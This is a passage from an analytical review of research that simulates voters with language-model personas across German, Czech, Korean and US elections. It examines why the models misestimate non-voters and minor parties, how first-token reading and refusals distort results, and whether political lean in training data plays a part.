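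The four models tested on Czech data handled turnout very differently. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never gave any persona a zero chance of voting. GPT-4o-mini did so for 2.7% of personas, and GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest version of GPT-4.1, for 61%. Official turnout was about 65%, so GPT-4.1-nano greatly overstated abstention even if all its other personas are counted as voters. Its party shares are based on the remaining 1,500 or so personas.

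A model can avoid ever predicting zero and still predict turnout poorly, for example by giving everyone a 95% chance of voting, or a 5% chance. But the counts do show that a model can predict mass abstention even when the persona assumes a vote. GPT-4.1-nano did this although each Czech persona ended with "I voted for", which ought to discourage abstention as much as the question put to GPT-4o in the German study did. Perhaps this was because the answer form had a separate question about turnout.

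The other reason for caution is that the models may have memorized the election result. Their training data ended in October 2023 or June 2024, at least two years after the election. To test this, Neruda and colleagues asked all four models directly for the turnout and result, with no persona, and averaged ten replies. GPT-4.1 missed the party shares by only 0.5 points, which made it about five times as accurate as the best simulation with thousands of personas. The researchers describe this as retrieving the result from its training data.

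The models did not just repeat the result in the simulation, or the error would have been nearer 0.5 than 2.5. But what they remembered may have pulled the totals in the right direction, and the comparison with polls favors the models because the pollsters didn't know the outcome. Holtdirk and colleagues cited bad totals for Germany as a sign that memory played no part, but the Czech totals were too accurate to support that argument.

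Neruda and colleagues see the value of the personas in showing how people and regions differ. In GPT-4o's predictions, support for the far-right SPD and the communist KSČM rose and fell with support for ANO, the populist party then in government. A separate panel study had found that voters moved from both parties to ANO late in the campaign. GPT-4o seems to have captured fairly well which parties attract similar voters, which is different from predicting each party's share accurately.

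### South Korea, 2017 to 2025

The clearest case of vanishing minor candidates is Korean. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, created 5,000 personas per election from census records and gave each a political orientation based on survey data. The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer relative of the Qwen2.5 models in the German study. These were its results for the presidential election of 2017, in percent:

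| Candidate | Position | Predicted | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Jae-in | centre-left | 71.3 | 41.1 |
| Hong Joon-pyo | conservative | 27.4 | 24.0 |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | centre | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| Yoo Seung-min | centre-right | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| Sim Sang-jung | left | 0.02 | 6.2 |

Sim's 0.02% is a single persona. Sim ran again in 2022 and won 2.4%, but the model predicted only three votes for Sim. Sim was the furthest-left candidate in 2017, so the model's error that year was the reverse of GPT-4o's error on Die Linke. But Ahn, a centrist, fared hardly better. The underestimated candidates were all outside the two main camps, not all at the ends of the spectrum.

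The description of the race accounts for much of this. When Kang rewrote the description of the 2017 race but kept the same model, Ahn's predicted share rose from 0.9% to 18.8%. A researcher who had tried only the first wording would have concluded that the model couldn't predict substantial support for Ahn.

Simulated abstention was about 1% in the three presidential elections and 6% to 7% in the two parliamentary ones. Real turnout in South Korea is far below 99%. However, the instructions asked for a candidate's name, and Kang counted repeated failures to give a valid name as abstentions, so the true share of predicted non-voters may be even lower than 1%. In the parliamentary elections, the personas chose between stand-ins such as "Democratic Party candidate" instead of named people, so the higher figure there may reflect invalid replies.

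Errors on the large parties varied by model and by election. In 2025, Qwen3 overestimated the winning Democratic candidate by almost 12 points, while EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, erred by 17 points toward the conservatives. In both parliamentary elections, Qwen3 instead overestimated the conservatives by about 5 points and predicted the wrong winner.

### American personas with no way to abstain

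Most tests on elections in the United States leave out non-voters. Argyle and colleagues left them out with GPT-3, and Li and Yao (2026) did the same for the 2024 presidential election in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*. They gave GPT-4.1 three options: Kamala Harris, Donald Trump or another candidate. The model's training text ended in June 2024, before Harris became the candidate, so it could not have included the result.

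The simplest personas contained little more than state, race, age and sex, and there were 1,000 for each of nine states. GPT-4.1 picked the right winner in every state except Nevada, but it misjudged the margins. In California it gave Harris 98.2% and Trump 0%, when the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. It also exaggerated the leading party's share in Maryland and Wyoming.

Li and Yao also found that GPT-4.1 generally gave too many votes to third-party candidates. California seems to be an exception, since the model's figures there leave 1.8% for other candidates, compared with 2.8% in reality. Much of the surplus may come from particular groups. With so few facts about each persona, GPT-4.1 exaggerated group tendencies, assigning 75% of Native American personas to third parties and every Black persona to Harris, whose real share among Black voters was 83%.

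Adding more detail to the personas did not help. Another language model invented a plausible income, education, marital status and similar facts for each persona. With these included, GPT-4.1 got only five of the nine states right, and its predictions shifted towards Harris in all nine.

Li and Yao then used real respondents from the 2024 wave of the ANES, the survey series that Argyle and colleagues had used. They kept the 2,882 people with complete answers, all of whom had named a candidate, so this sample also had no non-voters. GPT-4.1 predicted 61% of their votes correctly, compared with 65% for a logistic regression and 53% for predicting Harris for everybody. GPT-3 had earlier reached 85% or more, but its backstories could include party identification and ideology, which these personas lacked.

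### The midterm elections of November 2026

Two groups tried synthetic respondents on the 2026 midterms. Their errors point in opposite directions.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive US Senate races and uses GPT-6-sol, the newest model in the election tests described here. Verasight drew 1,000 personas for each state from a detailed population model, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and recent party identification figures. GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each persona would support each side, and Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before election day.

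The synthetic forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two main parties, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. This measure gives large misses extra weight. On average, the forecasts were 5.7 points too favourable to the Republicans, and the polls were 3.8 points too favourable. These are errors in the margin, so the error in each party's share is about half as large. GPT-6-sol correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls correctly predicted 10.

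Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially when synthetic surveys fail. It also chose the procedure used to represent the method. However, it committed to its forecasts before anyone had voted, and it reports a modest difference of one extra winner and about two points of error. Verasight had fitted its population model to an election that Trump won, so part of the Republican lean could come from that model rather than from GPT-6-sol.

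A two-party margin leaves out minor candidates and, like the Czech party shares, doesn't measure turnout. The only hint about non-voters comes from the breakdown by group. GPT-6-sol, the newest model in these tests, did worst on young people, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 also had trouble with independents in 2020. These are the people least attached to a party, and many of them are potential non-voters.

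In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) asked each persona about turnout before asking it to choose a candidate for the House of Representatives. The personas had a biography, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news, and they followed steps modelled on how people answer survey questions. They gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic facts had leaned less towards the Democrats, so the added detail moved the estimate towards the polling average and then well past it.

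The study measures its error against other polls, not votes. If the House polls leaned Republican by as much as the Senate polls did, the real error would be about 6 points instead of 10. The study covers a single week of simulated interviews, and its main result is again a margin between two parties. It shows that researchers can build turnout into the procedure, but we can't tell from a margin whether the right number of personas abstained.

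### Which errors recur

The table compares these results with those for Germany in 2017, including the lean towards the Greens and Die Linke that von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2026) emphasise in the journal version of their study. "Too many" and "too few" are relative to the benchmark in the last column.

| Election and study | Model | Non-voters | Extreme or minor parties | Large parties | Benchmark |
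|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 2017, von der Heyde and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Too many | Die Linke too many, AfD and small parties too few | About right | Survey |
| Germany 2017, Holtdirk and colleagues | GPT-4o | Far too few | Die Linke and AfD far too many, small parties too few | CDU/CSU too few, SPD slightly too many | Survey |
| EU 2024, von der Heyde and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Far too few | Far right too few in Germany | Winner right in 11 of 27 countries | Official |
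| Czech Republic 2021, Neruda and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Never certain of abstention | Small average error over all parties | Small average error over all parties | Official |
| Czech Republic 2021, Neruda and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano | Far too many | – | – | Official |
| South Korea 2017–2025, Kang | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Far too few | Far too few | Direction varies by election | Official |
| US 2024, Li and Yao | GPT-4.1 | Not an option | Mostly too many | Local favourite too many in safe states | Official |
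| US Senate 2026, Verasight | GPT-6-sol | Not scored | Not scored | Republicans too many | Official, preliminary |
| US House 2026, Jonaitis and colleagues | Language-model personas | Asked, not scored | Not scored | Democrats too many | Polls |

The most widespread error is predicting too few non-voters. It appears in Germany, across the EU and in South Korea, with models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and whether or not the prompt asks if the person will vote. The exceptions are GPT-3.5, which is the oldest model in the table, and two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-4.1-nano. Weaker models may predict more non-voters, but size can't be the whole explanation, because most of the small models in the German study predicted hardly any.

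Extreme parties show no comparable pattern. The only clear case of overestimation is GPT-4o, which gave too many votes to parties at both ends of the German spectrum. GPT-3.5 underestimated the far right for 2017, as did GPT-4-Turbo for 2024, and Korea's left-wing candidate received almost no simulated votes. The models usually underestimate minor parties, except in GPT-4.1's simulation of American voters, where personas could choose "another candidate" without naming one. That option may have attracted votes that a list of names would not.

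The direction of the error changes most easily for large parties, sometimes between two models on the same race. Models also exaggerate the differences between social groups in some cases and understate them in others. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and five co-authors at the Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents exaggerate these differences, as GPT-4.1 did in California. But GPT-6-sol understated them in the Senate races, and in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), the model's estimates for every group were too close to an even split.

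The studies that give a share of non-voters used models from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have begun to test GPT-6 models on opinions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) put eight policy questions to 640 Korean personas, mainly with GPT-6-sol. Each question offered two positions and no way to decline, so the study could not show whether the models tend to avoid abstaining. None of these studies has given a GPT-6 model the German personas with "non-voter" among the answers. Cost is probably not the obstacle, since each of Kang's simulations of 5,000 voters cost about 25 cents on a smaller model.

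## Do refusals and the way answers are read hide the non-voters?

Refusals and the way answers are read may hide some non-voters, but probably not most. If a model declines to answer and the researcher looks only at the first token, the refusal can go unrecorded and distort the results. But non-voters were also scarce in the 2024 European election study, where GPT-4-Turbo replied in words. GPT-3.5 produced too many non-voters, even though it often failed to name a vote at first.

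### What happens to a refusal

Holtdirk and colleagues suggest refusals as one possible reason for their models' errors, alongside biases in the training data. In the earlier version of their paper, they write that the model may refuse to answer the prompt, but in the revised version they write that it "avoids committing to certain answer categories". A model that refuses begins a reply such as "I cannot say how this person voted", whereas a model that avoids a category still answers but rarely picks that category. The revised explanation comes close to restating the finding, since it amounts to saying that the model predicts few non-voters because it rarely picks "non-voter".

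Outright refusals are the more testable idea, and the way the researchers read the answers would have made them invisible. Before a model writes anything, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. First-token reading uses these probabilities and ignores whatever the model would go on to write. Holtdirk and colleagues took the scores of only eight tokens, the ones that begin the eight permitted answers, and applied softmax to those. If $z_i$ is the score of answer *i* and $p_i$ its probability among all tokens, the result is

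$$\hat{p}(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{z_k}}=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}p_k}$$

This drops every other token and rescales the eight that remain to 100%. Here is an invented example for one persona, in which the other five answers have no probability at all:

| Start of the reply | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70% | – |
| Die Linke | 18% | 60% |
| SPD | 9% | 30% |
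| Non-voter | 3% | 10% |

The model usually declined to answer, but the recorded result shows only a person with a 60% chance of having voted for Die Linke.

### Refusals can push the share either way

Rescaling does not change the ratios between the answers' probabilities, so Die Linke is six times as likely as "non-voter" in both columns of the table. A refusal can therefore hide non-voters only if it replaces "non-voter" more often than it replaces a party.

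Suppose the same model would have given Die Linke 48%, SPD 24% and non-voter 28% if it had never learned to refuse. The next table compares two ways it could come to refuse 70% of the time.

| | No refusals | Refusals replace all answers equally | Refusals mostly replace "non-voter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | 48% | 14.4% | 18% |
| SPD | 24% | 7.2% | 9% |
| Non-voter | 28% | 8.4% | 3% |
| Refusal | 0% | 70% | 70% |
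| **Non-voter after rescaling** | **28%** | **28%** | **10%** |

The refusal rate is the same in the last two columns, but only one of them loses non-voters. A high refusal rate alone therefore can't explain the missing non-voters. We would also need to know what the model would have answered if it hadn't refused.

It's unclear which answers refusals would replace. "There is too little information to say" might well replace "non-voter", since both suit a persona with no party. But a model trained to be careful about politics should be least likely to name a party, particularly a controversial one, and "non-voter" is then the safest of the eight answers. That would produce too many non-voters and too few AfD voters. GPT-4o did the opposite, producing too few non-voters and too many AfD voters.

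A refusal can also be mistaken for an abstention. Holtdirk and colleagues warned in the first version of their paper that "Not solvable" can begin with the same token as "Non-voter". If 10 of the 70 percentage points of refusal in the first example began with that token, "non-voter" would appear to have 13% instead of 3%, and rescaling would raise this to 32.5%. In the revised version, they point out that the eight answers all begin with different tokens, but a refusal could still share its first token with one of them. This might explain Qwen2.5-3B's 25.5% non-voters, though there is no direct evidence for it.

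For GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so any answer outside the top 20 has no recorded probability. Such an answer must have less than a 5% chance, but rescaling can turn a small chance into a large one when refusals take up most of the total probability. Still, the interface can't be the general cause of the low non-voter shares, because six of the seven models with too few non-voters were Llama and Qwen models, which researchers can run themselves and whose scores they can see in full.

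### When the first token and the reply disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often first-token reading gets a model's answer wrong. They put 414 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They asked each question ten times, with the lettered options in a different order each time. They recorded the most probable option letter at the first token, then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to determine which option the reply gave.

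The two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, and in 13.3% for the largest, with 70 billion. The refusal rate also fell, from 51.4% for the smallest model to under 10% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but a considerable number were unrelated to sensitive topics. For example, a chat model may open with "Sure", and the probabilities of the option letters at that position then do little to predict the choice it makes a few words later.

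Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on MMLU, a set of exam questions with known answers, and the written replies were right more often than the first tokens. This counts against the argument that neither reading is the true one. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% from its text and 34.9% from its first tokens. The text scored lower on one subject, moral scenarios, because that model refused every question. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was less than two points.

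In most cases the written answers also changed less when the order of the options changed. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up that altered the questions more extensively, found the same and strongly cautions against relying on first tokens alone. The one exception it found was a Mistral model whose first tokens usually matched its text. For that model, first tokens and written answers were about equally stable.

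These results show that Holtdirk and colleagues chose a risky way to read zero-shot answers, as they acknowledge. The results are weaker evidence about the missing non-voters. The Pew questions asked for an opinion and gave no persona, and a model that declines to state its own view may still guess how a described stranger voted. The mismatches also shrink as models grow, yet GPT-4o, by far the most capable model in the German study, predicted as few non-voters as Llama-3.1-8B.

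### Eight ways to read the same models

The closest test on German voters comes from Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*. They generated 32 million simulated answers with ten open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run) and compared eight ways of obtaining an answer. Their data included the 2017 GLES, with the persona format and two-part question of the GPT-3.5 study, and the GLES from the 2025 election. They instructed the models to act as a political scientist predicting the response.

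Three of the methods use token probabilities, taken from the first token, from the first token with only the permitted answers allowed, or from the token after the fixed opening "My answer is". Another three force the model to reply in a fixed format, which is either a single answer, some reasoning followed by an answer, or a written probability for every answer. In the last two, the model writes freely and then classifies its own text, either choosing one answer or giving each a probability.

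The table shows how well each method did. The first two columns are estimates for Llama-3.1-8B on the 2017 German data, calculated from the regression coefficients that Ahnert and colleagues report. They averaged the TVD over subgroups such as women or East Germans, so it isn't directly comparable with the TVDs for whole samples given earlier. Agreement measures how often a model keeps its answer when the order or labels of the options change, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It covers models of 32 to 70 billion parameters on all four surveys in the study.

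| Method | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | TVD (lower is better) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| First token, other tokens blocked | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Token after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Fixed form, one answer | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Fixed form, reasoning first | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Fixed form, written probabilities | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
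| Free text, then one answer | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Free text, then probabilities | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

Holtdirk and colleagues essentially blocked the other tokens when they rescaled eight probabilities, and this method is among the worst compared here. Its TVD of 0.52 is twice that of written probabilities. On the 2025 data, which very probably came too late to be in the models' training data, the fixed-form and free-text methods again beat the first-token method by a wide margin.

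However, part of this gap may come from the prompts. In the published German prompts, the instruction for the token-based methods ends with an English sentence, while the instructions for the other methods are entirely in German. A model that has just read English may well start its reply in English. In the American data, where everything was in English, the models chose between Clinton, Trump and not voting in 2016. Here, by contrast, no method produced significantly better subgroup shares than the plain first token, and three were significantly worse, including the one with blocked tokens. But individual predictions were better with the fixed forms and free text than with the plain first token.

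The regression also assumes that a method helps or hurts every model equally. Ahnert and colleagues note that token-based methods can do about as well as other methods on individual predictions when the model is large, which matters for GPT-4o. TVD and macro-F1 also each combine all the answers, so a lower TVD could mean that the model now predicts the non-voters it had missed, or only that it stopped giving Die Linke a third of the vote.

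### Order, labels and wording

The first token of a model's answer partly reflects things unrelated to the question. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models without personas on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and repeated each question with the answers in different orders. If a question has *k* options, a model that responds only to their content should pick "A" in 1/*k* of the shuffled versions. All the models departed substantially from this rate, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer had an especially strong preference for "A".

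The researchers suspected that models choose "A" more often because it is a common first word in English sentences. To check, they relabelled option B as "I", which is even more common, and the small models then preferred "I". Using less common letters such as R, S and N somewhat reduced the preference for particular labels, but the position of an answer in the list then mattered more.

Averaging over all the orders cancels these preferences, and little else remained in the answers. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, then gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. Instruction-trained models varied more between questions but still did not resemble the population. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

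If the German results worked the same way, correcting for answer order would raise the predicted share of non-voters, since an even split over eight answers gives each answer 12.5%, close to the 14.5% of non-voters in the survey. But the German prompts contain a dozen facts about each person, which should move the answers away from an even split. The answers are also names, not letters, so the preference for "A" can't apply directly, though a preference for an answer's position or for a token that often starts a sentence could.

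Ahnert and colleagues tested for such effects in the GLES data by reversing the order of the answer options and by replacing names with letters. For 2017, neither change had a significant effect on average accuracy or TVD. For 2025, reversing the named options raised the TVD by 0.04. Yet the agreement column above shows that many individual answers changed, especially with token-based methods. These changes apparently cancel out in the average score, but a score that combines all the options could still hide a shift between two of them.

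Wang and colleagues found that most models had fewer mismatches between their first-token and written answers when told to begin with a single letter. They also tried a prompt format from earlier opinion studies, which included a sample question with the answer "C". With this prompt, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction, while its written answers stayed more evenly spread. A sample answer of "A/B/C" moved both kinds of answer towards A and B. In a vote prompt, a sample answer that names a party could have the same effect, though the zero-shot prompts in the German studies contain no such answer.

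### Asking again

GPT-3.5 also named no identifiable vote in 1,427 of its 9,525 initial completions (15%). Von der Heyde and colleagues prompted it again for those cases, which left 281 without an identifiable vote, and then once more, which left 87.

Not all of these were refusals, because the researchers also asked again when GPT-3.5 invented a party, wrote only "a left party", or did not make clear whether it meant the first or second vote. The rate also depended on how much information the prompt contained about the person. For the 377 personas with missing survey answers, 24% of the first completions did not name a vote when the prompt left the gaps open.

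Asking again has the same effect as rescaling, on average. In the first example, with 70% refusals, 1,000 replies would include 180 votes for Die Linke, 90 for the SPD, 30 non-voters and 700 refusals. Asking again in those 700 cases would add 126, 63 and 21 respectively. The answers in both rounds split 60:30:10, the same as after rescaling. The GPT-3.5 study therefore also removed most non-answers from its results, yet it still found too many non-voters, so removing refusals does not in itself make non-voters disappear.

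The 78 people who still had at least one completion missing were not typical of the sample. Of these, 67% identified with no party, compared with 22% of the others, and 15% had abstained, compared with 11%. A researcher who dropped them would therefore lose a slightly larger share of the non-voters than of the voters. But only 87 of the 9,525 completions were missing, so the effect on any share is less than one percentage point.

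Reading the full text also has weaknesses. After a manual check, von der Heyde and colleagues counted phrases such as *keine Partei* ("no party") as abstentions, and they report that one completion, which broke off before the party's name, was mistakenly recorded as a non-voter. If GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote "no party" to avoid the question, some of its surplus non-voters are evasions. Reading the full text doesn't help with a model like Mistral 7B, whose replies in the European election study were mostly evasive.

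### Counting only the most likely answer

Non-voters can also vanish when researchers add up the answers. Imagine 100 people who each have a 40% chance of choosing party A, a 35% chance of choosing party B and a 25% chance of abstaining. There are three ways to turn these chances into totals:

| | Party A | Party B | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each person's modal answer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
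| Average the probabilities | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Draw one random answer per person | about 40 | about 35 | about 25 |

Counting only modal answers removes party B as well as the non-voters, because it undercounts any answer that is often possible but seldom the most likely. Abstention is likely to be one of those answers.

The comparison by Ahnert and colleagues fits this. On the 2017 German data, asking for one answer gave a slightly better macro-F1 than asking for written probabilities, but a worse TVD (0.31 compared with 0.26). The difference in TVD was a little larger on the American data and almost zero for Germany in 2025. The two methods use different prompts as well as different ways of counting, so the gap can't be attributed to counting alone.

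Macro-F1 is computed from one prediction per person, so it depends on modal answers even when the vote shares don't. In the invented example, averaging gives exactly the right share of non-voters, but the F1 score for non-voters is zero.

Holtdirk and colleagues averaged the probabilities, so modal counting cannot explain their missing non-voters. GPT-4o's 1.9% is the average probability of abstention it assigned to respondents, after rescaling. With an average that low, at most 4 in every 100 respondents can have received a probability of 50% or higher. For nearly all respondents, "non-voter" therefore had little probability, at least at the first token, and was not a close second choice.

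## Do models favour the parties most prominent in their training data?

Models probably don't favour the parties most prominent in their training data, if prominence means how often the text mentions a party. If they did, they should overpredict the two large parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, but GPT-4o gave nearly all its surplus votes to Die Linke and the AfD. A left-leaning mix of opinions in the training text fits GPT-3.5's errors better, though it can't explain why GPT-4o predicted so many AfD votes.

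### Mentions, opinions and ratings

Holtdirk and colleagues first suggested that models favour parties that are dominant in the training data, but in their revised paper they point to "demographic and opinion-alignment biases". These are separate explanations, because a party can get heavy news coverage without many people writing in support of it. Other researchers blame preference training, a later stage in which developers train a model further on human ratings of its replies.

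If mentions matter, a model becomes more likely to predict a party's name as the next word the more often that name appears in its training data, whatever the text says about the party. Every German chancellor since 1949 has come from the CDU or the SPD, so models should over-predict those two. The prediction for the AfD is less clear because it probably gets a lot of coverage for its size.

If the opinions in the training text matter, and Green and Left supporters write more of that text than their numbers warrant, a model should treat their views as more common than they are. It should then give those parties too many votes and the AfD too few. Preference training could produce the same errors if the raters reward liberal answers. If that is the cause, a base model, which has learned only from text, shouldn't make them.

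The table groups the parties to match these predictions. It uses the vote shares, in percent, that Holtdirk and colleagues' zero-shot models predicted for 2017.

| | CDU/CSU and SPD | Greens and Die Linke | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survey** | 42.6 | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 33.2 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.5 | 14.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
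| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 34.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.8 | 41.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.5 | 20.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66.5 | 9.7 | 2.2 |

Five of the eight models gave the two large parties too many votes, as expected if models favour the parties mentioned most in their training data. But all five are small models, and CDU/CSU is also the most common answer in the survey. A weak model that can infer little from a description and defaults to the biggest party would produce the same surplus.

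Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B overestimate the left-wing share and underestimate the AfD's, as the other two explanations predict. GPT-3.5 did the same in the earlier German study. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B also overestimate the left-wing share, but they don't underestimate the AfD's. None of the three explanations predicts GPT-4o's estimate for the AfD, which is three times the party's true share.

### Does familiarity with a party turn into votes?

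Nobody seems to have counted how often a training corpus mentions each party and compared the counts with predicted vote shares. This comparison would be hard for the models in the German studies, because their developers have not released the training text.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured something related, namely how well a model predicts texts that each party produced. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text *t* of *L* tokens to which the model assigns the probability P(t), it is

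$$\mathrm{PPL}(t)=2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 on that text. If it gives every token 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, presumably because its training data contained more text like it.

Lerner and Yvon tested five base models and the chat version of each. They ranked five party families by a closely related measure, using election manifestos in ten languages. A family scores 4 if its texts are the most predictable in every language and 0 if they are the least predictable, so a model that treated all the families alike would give each a 2. Social democratic parties scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Parties to the left of the social democrats scored near the middle, between 1.5 and 2.2.

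If familiarity with a party's texts raised its predicted vote share, models should over-predict the SPD and under-predict the AfD. Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, which allows a direct check. Its chat version scored highest for familiarity with the texts of social democrats (3.0), followed by other left parties (2.0) and nationalists (0.8). Yet in the German simulation it over-predicted Die Linke and the AfD and under-predicted the SPD by three quarters. This is only one model, and a party's own manifesto is not the same as newspaper coverage of it.

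Kang counted how often the models' own reasoning, rather than their training text, mentioned Ahn Cheol-soo, the centrist who won 21.4% in 2017. The reasoning came from the Korean personas, which had to justify their choice in two or three sentences.

| Model | Reasoning mentions Ahn | Of these, vote for Ahn | Ahn's predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE | 0.7% | 97.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 34.4% | 1.7% |
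| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.6% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 22.0% | 34.5% | 9.2% |

EXAONE's personas rarely mentioned Ahn, but nearly all that did voted for Ahn. Qwen3's personas mentioned Ahn 15 times as often, but Ahn's vote share was the same because they considered Ahn and then chose someone else. Kang suspected at first that the models left out losing candidates because they were trained on texts written after the election, which treat the losers as marginal. But rewriting the prompt's description of the race brought Ahn's share close to the real result with Qwen3, without changing its training data. At least for Qwen3, prominence in the prompt mattered more than prominence in the training text.

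### Whose opinions do models reflect?

The revised German paper bases its explanation on *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans that differ in age, income, religion, political ideology and other traits. The study measures how closely a model agrees with each group, and contains nothing about how prominent any party is.

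For each question, the researchers asked how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. This is the Wasserstein distance, WD. With $D_m$ for the model's distribution of answers, $D_G$ for the group's and $N_q$ for the number of options, the agreement over a set of questions Q is

$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_m(q),D_G(q))}{N_q-1}\right)$$

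Suppose a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second option is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. A model that always picks the last option scores 0. The TVD would be the same for both models.

The scores below come from two models by each company, one trained only on text and the other given further training meant to bring its answers closer to what people want.

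| Group | OpenAI davinci (text only) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 | AI21 j1-grande (text only) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

The text-only models agreed most with moderates and people on low incomes. After preference training, OpenAI's model agreed most with liberals and with educated and well-off people. These groups resemble the workers who rated replies for an earlier OpenAI model, though Santurkar and colleagues caution that nobody outside the company knows who rated this one's replies. AI21's model changed much less, so preference training doesn't always have this effect.

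Text-davinci-003 is the version of GPT-3.5 that over-predicted the Greens and Die Linke in Germany, which makes preference training a plausible cause of that error. Its answers had become more liberal on average, but its agreement with every group in the table fell, including the very liberal. This is because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which made its answers far more uniform than those of any real group, even liberals. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

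### Was the lean there before preference training?

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the published training data of three language models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had two other language models classify samples of the English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

About 5% of the documents in OLMo's main training text took a political side. Left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. The ratio was higher in the two smaller datasets that OLMo's developers used afterwards, at 6.3 to 1 in the example dialogues and 4.5 to 1 in the preference-training data. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

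The researchers then compared the positions in the training text on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions in each model's answers. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo it was 0.92 after the main training, and further training raised it only to between 0.93 and 0.96. The lean therefore seems to come mostly from the text and to grow stronger with later training. Lerner and Yvon's results are consistent with this, since a base model and its chat version were bad at predicting almost exactly the same parties' texts.

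The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks. It is based on eight issues, and the stances in the four large text collections are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's training text about as well as its own.

It is also hard to reconcile with Santurkar and colleagues' text-only models, which were closest to moderates. The two studies may measure different things. Ceron and colleagues recorded whether a model supports or opposes a policy, and a model that supports more welfare and environmental protection can still answer much like a moderate American.

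Neither study used German text. That matters for the explanation's main claim because "left-leaning" in an American corpus may mean support for the Democrats, which is very different from voting for Die Linke.

### From a model's opinions to a persona's vote

These results all concern a model's default answers. With a persona prompt, the model predicts someone else's vote, and the prompt usually includes that person's politics, so a lean in the model's own answers may not carry over to the predicted votes.

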